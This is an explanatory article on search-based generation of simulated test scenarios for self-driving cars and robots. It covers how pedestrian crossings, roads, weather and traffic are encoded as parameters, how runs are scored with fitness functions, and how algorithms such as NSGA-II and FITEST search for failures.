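# Search-based generation of test scenarios for self-driving cars and robots: varying the environment, covering it, and keeping it realistic

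## How search generates a driving or robot test

Search-based testing uses an optimisation algorithm to invent test cases for software. For a self-driving car or a mobile robot, a test case is a simulated situation made up of a road or room, the light and weather, and the people and vehicles moving through it. The algorithm proposes a situation, runs the software in it, measures how close the run came to a failure, and uses that measurement to propose a harder one. Engineers use the method because a car can meet a practically unlimited number of situations, and the tests they write themselves tend to target weaknesses they already suspect.

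The *system under test* is the software being tested, which may be a single image-recognition model or all the software a car runs. The *ego vehicle* is the car that this software controls. A *scenario* describes the environment, the other actors and how they behave over time, in enough detail for a simulator to run it.

### From sensors to brakes

A highly automated car runs its software in stages, together called the stack. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang et al., 2021) describes the usual arrangement. Localisation works out where the car is from its sensors and a detailed map. Perception turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects and traffic signs, and prediction estimates where those objects will go next. Planning then picks a path for the next few seconds, and control converts the path into steering,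 throttle and brake commands. Simpler driver-assistance products skip some of these stages. A lane follower, for example, may replace the middle of the stack with one neural network.

Robots have much the same parts as self-driving cars. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, uses a restaurant robot as its example. The robot estimates its position from laser scans and wheel movement, plans a route between the tables, and must never exceed 0.8 m/s or run into a guest. Its components run at the same time, at different update rates, and pass messages to one another, so each one's behaviour depends on what the others are doing.

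Because of this dependence, it matters how much of the stack a test includes. A *component test* examines one part alone, for instance by checking whether an object detector's answers change when it is shown altered photographs. Each test takes little compute, so engineers can run huge numbers of them. A *system test* runs the parts together and checks whether the car got through the junction without hitting anything. The two can give different results for the same fault. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sudden glare that makes the camera software lose the vehicle in front for one frame. A component test records a failure, but in the full stack the object tracker very probably keeps following the vehicle through the missing frame, and nothing happens. If the software goes on missing a pedestrian, though, the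 car brakes too late, and whether anyone is hurt depends on the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance.

### Why driving alone is not enough

Showing that a car is safe by driving it and counting crashes takes a very large number of miles, because the worst crashes are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, compares automated cars with human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the probability of completing one mile without a death at that rate, a fleet that drives n miles without a death supports the claim that it is at least that safe with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ. Solving for n gives ln(1 − C) / ln(R), which is 275 million miles at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs on the way, the requirement rises to roughly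 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is no higher than the benchmark, would take 8.8 billion miles.

Part of this argument is now out of date. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, against 0.23 for human drivers on comparable streets. Waymo had earlier reported driving over 4 million miles a week, fast enough to pass 275 million by the summer of 2026. Waymo has therefore shown on the road that its cars cause far fewer serious injuries than human drivers do, though its published comparison does not separate out deaths.

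These miles cannot show that a car is safe before its release, which was the purpose Kalra and Paddock had in mind. They also cover only the conditions in which the cars drove. None of Waymo's cities in that data has much snow, and Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. A developer who changes the braking software, or wants to open in a new city, cannot collect another 275 million miles each time. Regulators have drawn a similar conclusion. Since August 2022, European Union rules have called for a minimum set of traffic scenarios when assessing an automated driving system (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023, *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars*). A scenario applies if it falls within the system's *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather, light and speeds in which the system is meant to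 work.

### What a simulator does

A simulator is a program that models the world in small time steps. At each step it works out where every car and pedestrian is, generates what the ego vehicle's sensors would record, and passes this to the system under test. It then moves the car according to the steering and braking commands the system returns. Simulated tests injure nobody, can be repeated exactly or with one thing changed, and can be run in enormous numbers. By 2021 Waymo had reported more than 15 billion simulated miles. But simulated friction, material deformation and sensor noise all differ somewhat from their real counterparts, as Chur and colleagues note.

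The exchange just described is a *closed-loop test*, because the system's own actions change what it senses next. The literature often calls this online testing, which Ul Haq, Shin and Briand define in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* as testing a system while it runs embedded in a driving environment. An *offline test* feeds the system fixed recorded inputs and checks its answers. Suppose the driver in a recording braked for a cyclist and the software under test decides not to. The recorded images still show the view from a slowing car, so the tester learns little about what would have happened next. For this reason, most scenarios taken from recorded drives work only offline, according to Hauer and Holzmüller's German paper on optimising driving scenarios, *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten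 und autonomen Fahrsystemen* (2019). Converting them to closed loop is hard and sometimes impossible.

Component tests are often offline and system tests are often closed-loop, but either can be run the other way. An engineer can replay a recording through an entire stack, or test a single perception model in a closed loop by connecting it to a simple controller.

### A pedestrian steps out

In the running example, a car drives along a straight road and a pedestrian steps off the kerb and walks across its path. Three numbers define the scenario: the car's speed (the ego speed), the trigger distance (how far the car is from the crossing point when the pedestrian sets off) and the pedestrian's speed.

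The car stops in time if its stopping distance is shorter than the trigger distance. A car at speed v that takes t seconds to notice the pedestrian and apply the brakes, then slows at a constant rate a, travels v·t + v²/(2a) before stopping. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², the car travels 6.9 m before braking starts and 13.8 m while braking, about 20.7 m in total. If the trigger distance is 25 m, it stops more than 4 m short of the pedestrian.

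Suppose that at dusk the perception software needs a few more frames to reliably detect a dark figure against a dark road, and the delay grows to 1 s. With the same braking, the car now needs about 27.7 m to stop and hits the pedestrian at roughly 22 km/h. The extra half second turns a safe stop into a collision, but only at this combination of speed and distance. At 30 km/h, the car would stop in 13.3 m in the same light.

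The pedestrian's speed matters too, but a higher speed does not always make a collision more likely. Suppose the pedestrian starts 2 m from the edge of the car's path and the car is 1.8 m wide. In the dusk run, the front of the car reaches the crossing point 2.1 s after the trigger. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h is then in the middle of the path and gets hit, while one running at 12 km/h has been clear of it for about a second.

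### The search loop

To run a search, an engineer must supply a range for each parameter and a *fitness function*. All the combinations of values within the ranges make up the *search space*. The fitness function computes a number from each run that expresses how close the run came to a failure. For the crossing, the simplest choice is the margin by which the car stops short of the pedestrian, and the search looks for runs with smaller margins. A separate rule, the *oracle*, decides whether a run passed or failed, in this case by checking whether the car touched the pedestrian.

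In this example of the loop, every scenario takes place in daylight, with a delay of 0.5 s and a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h. The algorithm *samples* a few scenarios at random (A to C below), *simulates* each one and *scores* it. It then *selects* C, which has the smallest margin, and *varies* it by changing its numbers slightly, which produces D and E.

| Scenario | Ego speed | Trigger distance | Car stops after | Margin |
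|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 km/h | 40 m | 9.1 m | 30.9 m |
| B | 40 km/h | 35 m | 14.4 m | 20.6 m |
| C | 50 km/h | 25 m | 20.7 m | 4.3 m |
| D (from C) | 45 km/h | 26 m | 17.4 m | 8.6 m |
| E (from C) | 55 km/h | 24 m | 24.3 m | −0.3 m |

E is a gentle collision. The algorithm would drop D, keep E and repeat from E. Hauer and Holzmüller give the usual reasons for stopping: no better scenario turns up, the number of rounds reaches a limit, or the computing time runs out. Real searches keep a population of scenarios and combine them as well as making small changes to them. They also measure the actual gap between car and pedestrian during the run, because a stopping margin alone would count the runner in scenario E as hit.

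Search is useful when each run takes a long time, but unnecessary with three parameters and a formula. In *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues tested PeVi, an industrial camera system that warns a driver about pedestrians in poor visibility. One simulation took about two minutes. Their version of the crossing had five parameters: the car's speed (3.5 to 90 km/h), the pedestrian's speed (3.5 to 18 km/h), the pedestrian's walking direction, and two coordinates for the pedestrian's starting position. Testing every combination of ten values for each would take 100,000 runs, or about 139 days of computing. The team allowed 150 minutes, enough for about 75 runs.

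Within that budget they searched for scenarios that were bad on three measures at once: the smallest distance between pedestrian and car, the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the zone where PeVi must give its most urgent warning, and the shortest time to collision. To help the search, they used a *surrogate model*, a learned model that predicts a simulation's result without running it. Over 40 repetitions, from the 30-minute mark onward, the search found scenarios that were significantly worse for the car than those from random sampling. In some examples PeVi missed a pedestrian directly in front of the car, or raised the alarm almost at the moment of impact. An expert at the partner company confirmed that manual testing had not produced these cases. This is the result that practitioners care about most, but it rests on one expert's judgement of a set of examples, with no count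 of how many distinct faults caused them.

In that study, the simulator, PreScan, let the algorithm change only the car and the pedestrian. Engineers had to set the fog, rain, road shape and parked cars by hand, so the search never varied them. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) later applied the same kind of test to a complete driving system, Baidu's Apollo, in the SVL simulator. An evolutionary algorithm alters the path of a pedestrian who crosses from the right in front of the car. Its objective combines the car's distance from other road users, its progress towards its destination and the number of accidents.

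### Where the method comes from

The method has roots in two fields, one of which is software engineering. Cohen dates search-based testing to work by Miller and Spooner in 1976. In 2001, Harman and Jones coined the wider term "search-based software engineering" for recasting engineering tasks as optimisation problems.

Control engineers developed much the same method, which they call *falsification*. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines it as finding disturbances x in the environment that make the resulting behaviour f(x) violate a stated safety property. The property is usually a formula about signals over time, such as "the gap to the pedestrian always stays above zero". The formula gives each run a number, called its robustness, which is large when the run stays far from a violation and negative when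 the run violates the property. For the crossing, robustness is the smallest gap during the run. An optimiser searches for disturbances that lower the robustness, and any run with negative robustness is a counterexample. Tools such as S-TaLiRo and Breach work this way, and researchers are now trying language models in place of the optimiser, as in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

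Search was used to test driver assistance before the wave of papers that began in 2016. Bühler and Wegener (2004), in *Automatic Testing of an Autonomous Parking System Using Evolutionary Computation*, compared two fitness functions for a self-parking car, one based on distance and one on area, and the search converged faster with the area measure. They later tested a brake assistant in papers from 2005 and 2008. The 2016 PeVi study added a physics-based simulator with a camera in the loop, and learned models to reduce the time spent running it, around the time self-driving cars made the problem urgent.

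### Four questions about a failure

The value of a failure found by search, such as the dusk collision, depends on four things. The first is *coverage*, meaning which other speeds, distances and lighting conditions the search reached, and whether it returned many copies of the same crash. The second is whether the failure is *valid*, meaning possible, within the operational design domain, and avoidable by a competent system. For example, a car doing 50 km/h cannot avoid a pedestrian who steps out 6 m ahead, because it travels 6.9 m before the brakes respond. The third is *likelihood*, or how often such a crossing would occur in real operation. The fourth is *fidelity*, or whether the real camera, on a real road at dusk, would have caused the same extra half-second delay.

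## Turning an environment into searchable parameters

A search could vary the pedestrian crossing because three numbers described it completely. A wet mountain road or a cluttered warehouse has no such obvious description, so an engineer has to choose one, called the *encoding* or representation. The search will never test a situation that the encoding cannot produce.

### From a sentence to a set of values

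Engineers usually turn a scenario into numbers in steps. Menzel and colleagues proposed three levels of abstraction, which Schütt and colleagues describe. A *functional scenario* is plain language that an expert can read, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of a car at dusk". A *logical scenario* adds parameters and gives each one a range or a probability distribution, for instance an ego speed of 30 to 60 km/h and a trigger distance of 20 to 40 m. A *concrete scenario* has one value for every parameter (50 km/h, 25 m), which a simulator needs to run it. Neurohr and colleagues later added an *abstract scenario* between the functional and logical levels. It states the content formally, so that a program can read it, but mostly leaves out the numbers.

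A search typically stays within one logical scenario and uses its parameter ranges as the search space, as the PeVi study did with five parameters. Adding a second pedestrian, or making the first one turn back halfway, produces a different logical scenario, which an algorithm that only adjusts parameter values cannot reach.

The German PEGASUS project sorted the contents of a scenario into layers. There are now six: roads, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes such as roadworks, objects such as cars and animals, weather and light, and digital information. According to Schütt and colleagues, most methods vary the objects, so the road and weather stay as the tester set them.

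### Light and weather

Sun height, fog density and rainfall are easy to encode because they are already quantities. The driving simulator CARLA has settings for cloudiness, precipitation, wind, fog and the sun. One number gives the sun's height in degrees above the horizon, and it turns negative after sunset. Lowering it from 2° to −2° gradually takes the scene from the last sunlight into dusk. This gradual change matters because search works only if scenarios similar to a promising one tend to be promising too.

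Coarser descriptions can leave out the interesting cases. In *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2024) trained a learning agent to arrange collisions, giving it the time of day as morning, noon or night. A search that could set only those three values would never produce the dusk collision from the running example. *Txt2Sce* (2025), which builds scenarios from written reports, stores the sun's position and the visual range as numbers, but sorts each into five bins when discarding near-duplicates.

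Weather type is harder, because rain, fog and snow have no natural order. If an engineer numbers them 1, 2 and 3, an algorithm that takes small steps will treat fog as halfway between rain and snow. The algorithm can instead pick a new category at random, as *Txt2Sce* does when it chooses whether a vehicle's speed changes along a straight line, a cubic curve or a sine curve. The search then has no guidance on that parameter.

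*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) ranks 49 disturbances to a car's camera images, such as blur, fog and noise, by how badly each one degraded a lane-keeping network, DAVE-2, over 2,450 runs. The search uses a disturbance's rank as its value, so a small step leads to a disturbance of similar strength. But the ranking comes from one network. Another system might cope well with fog and badly with blur, and the ranking would then mislead the search.

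### Roads

Researchers have tried several ways to encode a road's shape as numbers. *Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation* (Gambi, Mueller and Fraser, 2019) adapts a method from video games that generate their own landscapes. Its tool, AsFault, generated road networks and evolved them to make a lane-keeping system drive out of its lane. It caused up to twice as many lane departures as random testing. A master's thesis by Müller, one of AsFault's creators, describes a similar generator. It represents a road as a chain of segments, each either a straight of up to 300 m or a turn of up to 120° around a pivot 1 to 50 m away. Mutation replaces one segment with a new random one, and crossover cuts two roads and swaps their ends. In both cases, the road beyond the change rotates to fit.

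Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, presented DeepJanus, which describes a road by a row of control points with a smooth curve, a Catmull-Rom spline, running through them. Their starting roads had ten points 25 m apart, and mutation moved one of them. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), which uses the same encoding, explains that each stretch of the curve depends on only four points, the two at its ends and the next one out on each side. Moving a point therefore changes at most four stretches, so the search can keep a bend that gave the car trouble and alter another. Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa (2021), in *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing*, instead use an encoding based on Bézier curves, in which moving a control point affects the whole road.

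A road can also be described by a list of curvatures, where curvature is one divided by the radius of the bend. A starting point, an initial heading and the curvature at every distance fix a road's course completely (*Generation of Complex Road Networks Using a Simplified Logical Description*, 2020). In *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems*, Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022) start every road at the same point and heading, and use five curvature values between −0.07 and 0.07, so the tightest bend has a radius of about 14 units. Each value applies for 15 units of distance on a map 200 units square. Raising the first value by 0.01 turns the rest of the road by 0.15 radians, or nearly 9°, and moves a point 60 units further on by about 9 units. The later bends keep their shape, however, and a lane keeper should respond to the bends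 rather than the compass direction.

Describing a road by its curvature makes it much easier to generate a usable one than picking random points on the map. Peltomäki and colleagues drew 5,000 random roads with each method and counted a road as valid if it stayed on the map, did not cross itself and had no excessively steep turns. With five curvature values, the probability of a valid road was 0.48, so getting 1,000 valid roads takes about 2,100 attempts. With six random points, the probability was 0.0036, so it takes about 278,000.

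*Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) notes that lists of curvature values can express only some of all possible roads, and that longer lists allow more complicated ones. Peltomäki and colleagues compared their generator with Frenetic, a genetic algorithm whose initial roads had 15 to 25 points. In two hours their generator found 31.3 failing roads on average, against 21.5 for Frenetic and 8.7 for random search. Its failing roads were more alike than Frenetic's, with a median difference of 11.5 against 16.9. They attributed part of this to Frenetic's longer roads, but the algorithms also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the encoding mattered.

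Holding parts of the environment fixed narrows the search further. Riccio and Tonella always used a flat two-lane asphalt road on a clear day, so DeepJanus could not find failures that required a hill crest, a low sun or a wet surface.

A well-chosen encoding ensures that neighbouring values give similar scenes, but the system may still react very differently to them. Peltomäki and colleagues show two six-point roads that look almost the same. The largest share of the car's body to leave the lane was 26% on one road and 99% on the other. They say a person would drive both equally well. Testers want to find such abrupt changes in behaviour, but the score gives little indication that one is near.

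### Broken candidates

Random changes often produce scenes that make no sense, such as a road that crosses itself or a pedestrian standing inside a parked van. Unless the tester removes them, the search records failures on roads that nobody could drive and generates more roads like them. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (2022) therefore checks each road's geometry before simulating it and does not count a rejected road as a failure.

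Rejecting invalid candidates is simple but can be slow. Müller's generator at first built a complete road and discarded it if it crossed itself. This was very slow because roads easily turned back on themselves or ran into a corner. The next version checked after every segment and backtracked when the newest one caused a crossing. It still got stuck in corners, so Müller added a rule discarding any segment that took the road further from the point opposite its start. The rule made dead ends less likely, but it also shrank the search space, as the encoding does, by excluding every road that doubles back, including mountain hairpins.

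Other tools try again from the same parent. DeepJanus repeats a mutation until the road is valid. Müller's generator retries a failed crossover, with a rising chance of giving up, and fills any gaps in the next generation with the best roads from the current one.

A tool can also repair a candidate road. Blattner, Kehrer and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding*, noticed that their highest-scoring roads were jagged. Their tool, Frenilla, smooths every new road with a spline, then removes those that still cross themselves, bend too sharply or leave the map. None of the 1,174 roads they simulated was invalid, compared with about half of Frenetic's. They acknowledge that the literature has no agreed definition of "too sharp", so the count depends partly on the threshold they chose.

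Sometimes the encoding can rule out the fault altogether. For example, a road between two junctions may have to turn through exactly 90°, whatever its other dimensions. *Road Network Variation Based on HD Map Analysis* (2022) ensures this by calculating one parameter from the others. The angle a road turns through is its curvature summed along its length. An arc contributes its curvature times its length, and each spiral that eases a car into or out of the arc contributes half the arc's curvature times the spiral's length. If the arc has a radius of 20 m (curvature 0.05 per metre) and each spiral is 10 m long, the spirals turn the road by 0.25 radians each. A right angle is 1.57 radians, so the arc must supply the other 1.07 and be 21.4 m long. The generator can therefore draw the radius and spiral lengths at random, then calculate the arc length that makes the turn a right angle.

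### Traffic, obstacles and terrain

Other vehicles need parameters that describe their behavior over time. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) gives each vehicle a speed and a maneuver (going straight, changing to the left lane or changing to the right lane) for every second, so three vehicles over 20 seconds take 120 parameters. This covers many traffic situations, but it can't represent a driver who drifts halfway over the lane marking and stays there. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) begins instead with the ego vehicle's route and the type, position and orientation of every moving object.

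A parameter list of fixed length also fixes the number of road users. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) avoids this by letting mutation add or remove vehicles between a minimum and a maximum. *scenoRITA*, a generator that can alter every property of an obstacle during the search, reportedly found more violations and produced more varied scenarios than earlier generators. Its developers credit the encoding, though they also added new oracles and a way to remove duplicates.

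For a drone or an indoor robot, the environment is often described as a list of boxes. Each box needs three coordinates for its position, three numbers for its size and an angle for its rotation, so four boxes need 28 numbers. The same four boxes can be listed in 24 different orders, so an algorithm that compares layouts number by number may treat two identical rooms as very different unless it first sorts the boxes, for instance by position.

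Terrain for a walking robot can be represented as a *height map*, a grid of ground heights. A patch 10 m square with a height every 5 cm has about 40,000 values. A height map can represent almost any ground without overhangs, but changing the heights independently produces ground covered in spikes. A search can instead vary the settings of a terrain generator, such as slope, stair height and roughness. Almost every combination then produces plausible ground, but a staircase with one broken step will not appear unless someone has written a setting for it. Some researchers train a network on real scenes and search over its internal parameters, hoping to get scenes that are both plausible and varied.

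### Scenes as programs

Scenario languages can directly express relations that are awkward to encode as a list of numbers, such as the requirement that a pedestrian stand behind a parked van, wherever the van is. In Scenic, developed at the University of California, Berkeley, the user describes a scene in a short program that places objects relative to one another, gives uncertain quantities a distribution, and sets conditions that every scene must satisfy. The software then samples concrete scenes and discards any that break a condition. The program thus amounts to a logical scenario with built-in validity rules.

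ASAM's *Abstract road network*, a chapter of the industry standard OpenSCENARIO, lets an author describe a road abstractly, without specifying a map file, so the same scenario can run wherever a suitable road exists. A search can vary the numbers in such a scenario program, but changing the program's structure is harder because a small edit can produce an entirely different scene.

### What incompatible encodings cost

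For years, research groups built their tools around their own scenario formats, simulators and driving systems. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor, two search tools for the LGSVL simulator (the SVL used in the Apollo pedestrian tests). They set up their scenarios differently, so neither could easily reuse the other's. After LGSVL's developers discontinued it, both tools became hard to run or to move to another simulator.

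Drivora, released in January 2026, replaces these formats with one template for CARLA. The template lists the ego vehicles, other vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles, map region, weather and traffic lights. It describes behaviour at a low level, so a lane change, for example, becomes a series of points for the vehicle to follow. Cheng and colleagues argue that the various formats can all be translated into this template, and they have connected five published search methods and 12 driving systems to Drivora. In one demonstration, three cars running the same software blocked one another and none could proceed, a failure that a test with a single ego vehicle cannot reveal. They have published only demonstrations so far and have yet to compare the methods systematically.

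The template gives an obstacle a type and a location but no size or rotation, and its roads come from CARLA's ready-made towns, so it would have to be extended to support the road searches described above. Low-level points are also awkward to search over directly, because shifting one can turn a smooth lane change into a swerve that no car could follow. This is one reason to search over higher-level parameters and translate them into points only when a scenario runs.

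### How fast the space grows

If a scenario has ten parameters and the tester tries five values of each, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, concrete scenarios. At 30 seconds each, the length of a run in PerturbationDrive, one simulator would need about 9.3 years. Cheng and colleagues found that the number of scenarios Drivora completes rises almost in proportion to the number of simulators running in parallel, so a hundred of them might finish in 34 days. But adding one more parameter multiplies the number of scenarios by five, and trying ten values of each of the original ten parameters would take one simulator about 9,500 years.

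Five values also leave wide gaps. Spread evenly over sun heights from −10° to 90°, they fall at −10°, 15°, 40°, 65° and 90°, and all of dusk lies between the first two. Schütt and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mori and colleagues tested a perception network on grids and estimated its behaviour between the grid points. The estimation error shrank as the grid became finer, then stopped shrinking, because the network's behaviour had isolated outliers that a grid can miss. Mori and colleagues suggest sampling from distributions or optimising over the ranges instead. With PerturbationDrive's default limit of 7,500 runs, a search would take 62.5 hours and could visit fewer than one in a thousand of the grid's scenarios, so its results depend heavily on which ones it picks.

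## Objectives and search algorithms

Once an engineer has encoded the environment, a search needs a score to rank the runs and an algorithm that uses those scores to propose new scenarios.

### Scoring a run

Four fitness functions are common. A search calculates each from the positions and speeds that the simulator logs at every time step t.

| Fitness function | Formula | Search tries to make it |
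|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | minₜ d(t), where d(t) is the gap between car and pedestrian | small |
| Time to collision | minₜ d(t)/c(t), where c(t) is the speed at which the gap is closing | small |
| Lane deviation | the largest value of y(t), the car's distance from the lane centre | large |
| Speed at closest approach | v(t*), the car's speed at the moment t* when d(t) is smallest | large |

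Minimum distance is the simplest objective, and Cheng and colleagues use it in Drivora to guide searches for collisions. But it can rank runs badly. For example, a car that passes a parked van at 0.5 m in full control scores as closer to failure than one that brakes hard and stops 1 m from a child. Time to collision avoids this because it estimates how soon the car and the obstacle would meet if neither changed speed or direction, and a car driving past a van is not heading for it. In the daylight run that stopped 4.3 m short of the pedestrian, the time to collision was 1.8 s when the pedestrian stepped out and fell to 1.1 s when the car was moving at 28 km/h and still braking. *DeepQTest* (2023), which uses a learning agent to arrange collisions for Apollo, compared three scores and did best overall with the one based on time to collision.

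Speed at closest approach separates a bump from a fatal impact, which minimum distance cannot do because it is zero for every collision.

The exact definition of an objective also affects which scenarios the search favors. In *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023) tested an automated valet parking system with a pedestrian who appears from behind a parked car. They measured the pedestrian's distance from the front of the car, so the search favored scenarios in which the car drives into the pedestrian over ones in which the pedestrian walks into its side. The earlier study they were replicating, of an emergency braking system, also rewarded scenarios in which the system was confident that it had detected the pedestrian, so a crash pointed to a fault in the braking logic rather than in the detector.

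### Why pass or fail is not enough

If the fitness function is just the oracle's verdict, with 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, the search amounts to guessing until it finds a failure. In the first round of the worked search, scenarios A, B and C had margins of 30.9, 20.6 and 4.3 m. All three passed, so each would score 0, and the scores would give no basis for varying C instead of A. If one scenario in 1,000 fails, guessing takes 1,000 runs on average to find the first failure, or 33 hours at PeVi's two minutes a run.

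*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in MORLOT, a tool that rewards a learning algorithm for making a car violate any of six requirements. The reward for violating the traffic-rule requirement stays at zero until the car breaks a rule. On each of two routes, MORLOT caused one traffic violation in 20 four-hour runs, while random testing caused none. On a third route, where violations were easier to cause, both methods averaged a little over one per run.

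### NSGA-II step by step

Adding two objectives into a single score requires the engineer to decide how many metres of distance are worth one metre per second of speed. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Deb and colleagues published in 2002, avoids this decision because it compares scenarios by *dominance*. In testing, one scenario dominates another if it is at least as dangerous on every objective and more dangerous on at least one.

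Suppose four further runs of the crossing, labelled afresh, give these results:

| Run | Closest distance (minimise) | Speed at that moment (maximise) | Dominated by | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 m | 8 m/s | none | 1 |
| B | 2.0 m | 12 m/s | none | 1 |
| C | 1.0 m | 6 m/s | A | 2 |
| D | 3.0 m | 10 m/s | B | 2 |

A came closer than C and was faster, so it dominates C, and B dominates D for the same reason. A and B do not dominate each other, because A came closer and B was faster. They form the first *front*. Once the algorithm sets them aside, nothing dominates C or D, so C and D form the second front.

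The whole algorithm has six steps:

1. Sampling. The algorithm draws a population of N scenarios and simulates them. Nejati and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each parameter's range into N equal slices and takes one value from each. With ten scenarios and ego speeds from 30 to 60 km/h, each 3 km/h slice supplies one speed.
2. Tournament selection. To choose a parent, the algorithm picks two scenarios at random and keeps the one from the better front. If both are in the same front, the one with more space around it wins (step 6).
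3. Crossover. The algorithm mixes the values of two parents. Simulated binary crossover, a common choice, turns ego speeds of 40 and 50 km/h into a pair such as 42 and 48, with the same average.
4. Mutation. Each of the n parameters changes slightly with probability 1/n, so a child gets one change on average.
5. Sorting by dominance. After simulating the N children, the algorithm pools them with their N parents and sorts all 2N into fronts.
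6. Crowding distance. The algorithm fills the next population one front at a time. If a front does not fit, it keeps the scenarios that are furthest from their neighbours.

As an example of the last step, suppose the first front also contained P (0.7 m, 8.5 m/s) and Q (1.4 m, 10 m/s), and only three places were left. For each objective, the algorithm divides the difference between a scenario's two neighbours by the range of the whole front, then adds the results to get the crowding distance. P lies between A and Q, so its crowding distance is (1.4 − 0.5)/1.5 + (10 − 8)/4 = 1.1. Q lies between P and B, so its distance is (2.0 − 0.7)/1.5 + (12 − 8.5)/4 = 1.74. The algorithm always keeps A and B, which are at the ends of the front, and fills the third place with Q, which has a larger crowding distance than P.

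Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out. Because parents compete with their children, a dangerous scenario survives until enough better ones displace it. With a population of 100, a budget of 1,000 runs is enough for the initial population and only nine generations. The search returns scenarios with a range of trade-offs between closeness and speed, but these may not include every way the car can fail.

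### Many requirements at once

Dominance helps less as the number of objectives grows. If a scenario's scores on different objectives are unrelated, the probability that one of two scenarios dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ for m objectives. This is 1/2 for two objectives and 1/512 for ten. With many objectives, nearly every scenario is therefore in the first front, and the algorithm has little basis for choosing between them.

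In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) tested SafeDrive, an industrial system that combines cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. These features can send conflicting commands. For example, cruise control may accelerate to follow the car ahead just as pedestrian protection brakes. An integration component decides which command the car carries out. They wanted a test for every combination of a branch in that component's code and a safety requirement.

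Their algorithm, FITEST, scores each combination from 0 to 3. A score above 2 means the run never reached the branch. A score between 1 and 2 means the run reached it, but the integration component did not replace the responsible feature's command with a less safe one. A score between 0 and 1 means the component did replace it, and the score measures how far the car was from violating the requirement. A score of 0 is a failure. For some requirements, the team had to invent a distance. For the speed limit, they used one divided by the excess speed, and set it to zero once the car was 10 km/h over.

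For each combination it has not yet achieved, FITEST keeps the one scenario that came closest, instead of looking for trade-offs. When a scenario scores 0, FITEST saves it in an archive and drops that objective, so later generations need fewer simulations. On average, it found 5.9 interaction failures in one version of SafeDrive and 7.2 in another, more than twice as many as with scores that measured only code coverage, or coverage combined with distance to a violation. SafeDrive's engineers confirmed that these were real faults they had not known about. FITEST needs the source code of the integration component, and its archive holds only one example of each failure, which gives little information about how widely the failure occurs.

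### Narrowing the search with decision trees

NSGAII-DT, also from 2018, alternates between NSGA-II and a decision tree, a model that sorts scenarios through a series of yes/no questions such as "is the ego speed above 40 km/h?". The algorithm trains the tree on the runs so far to find the regions that contain the most critical scenarios. NSGA-II then searches those regions, and the algorithm builds a new tree from the results.

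Nejati and colleagues tried to replicate the results of NSGAII-DT. In the original study, the method ran for 24 hours on the emergency braking system, at 1.2 minutes a run. In the replication, it ran for 300 minutes on the valet parking system, at 19 seconds a run, and the experiment was repeated ten times. Both budgets allowed about 1,000 runs. NSGAII-DT found 1.8 times as many distinct critical scenarios as plain NSGA-II in the original study, and 2.7 times as many in the replication.

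Two scenarios counted as distinct if they differed in any input value, so the same crash at 50.0 and 50.1 km/h counted twice. This measure favours an algorithm that concentrates on a small region. In the replication, the tree-guided search also had a better front at first, measured by the area of objective space it covered, but plain NSGA-II had caught up by the end. The tree-guided search seems to have found bad scenarios sooner and then produced many more like them. A practical advantage of the trees is that an engineer can read the conditions for a crash directly from them. But a tree trained on a few hundred runs can wrongly mark a dangerous region as safe, and the search will then spend little time there.

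### Replacing simulations with predictions

The PeVi study avoided some simulations by using learned models to predict scenarios' scores. Of 14 testing tools with surrogate models that Nejati and colleagues reviewed, eight used the models this way. The search can end up favoring scenarios that the model scores wrongly, so some real simulations are needed to correct the model's mistakes.

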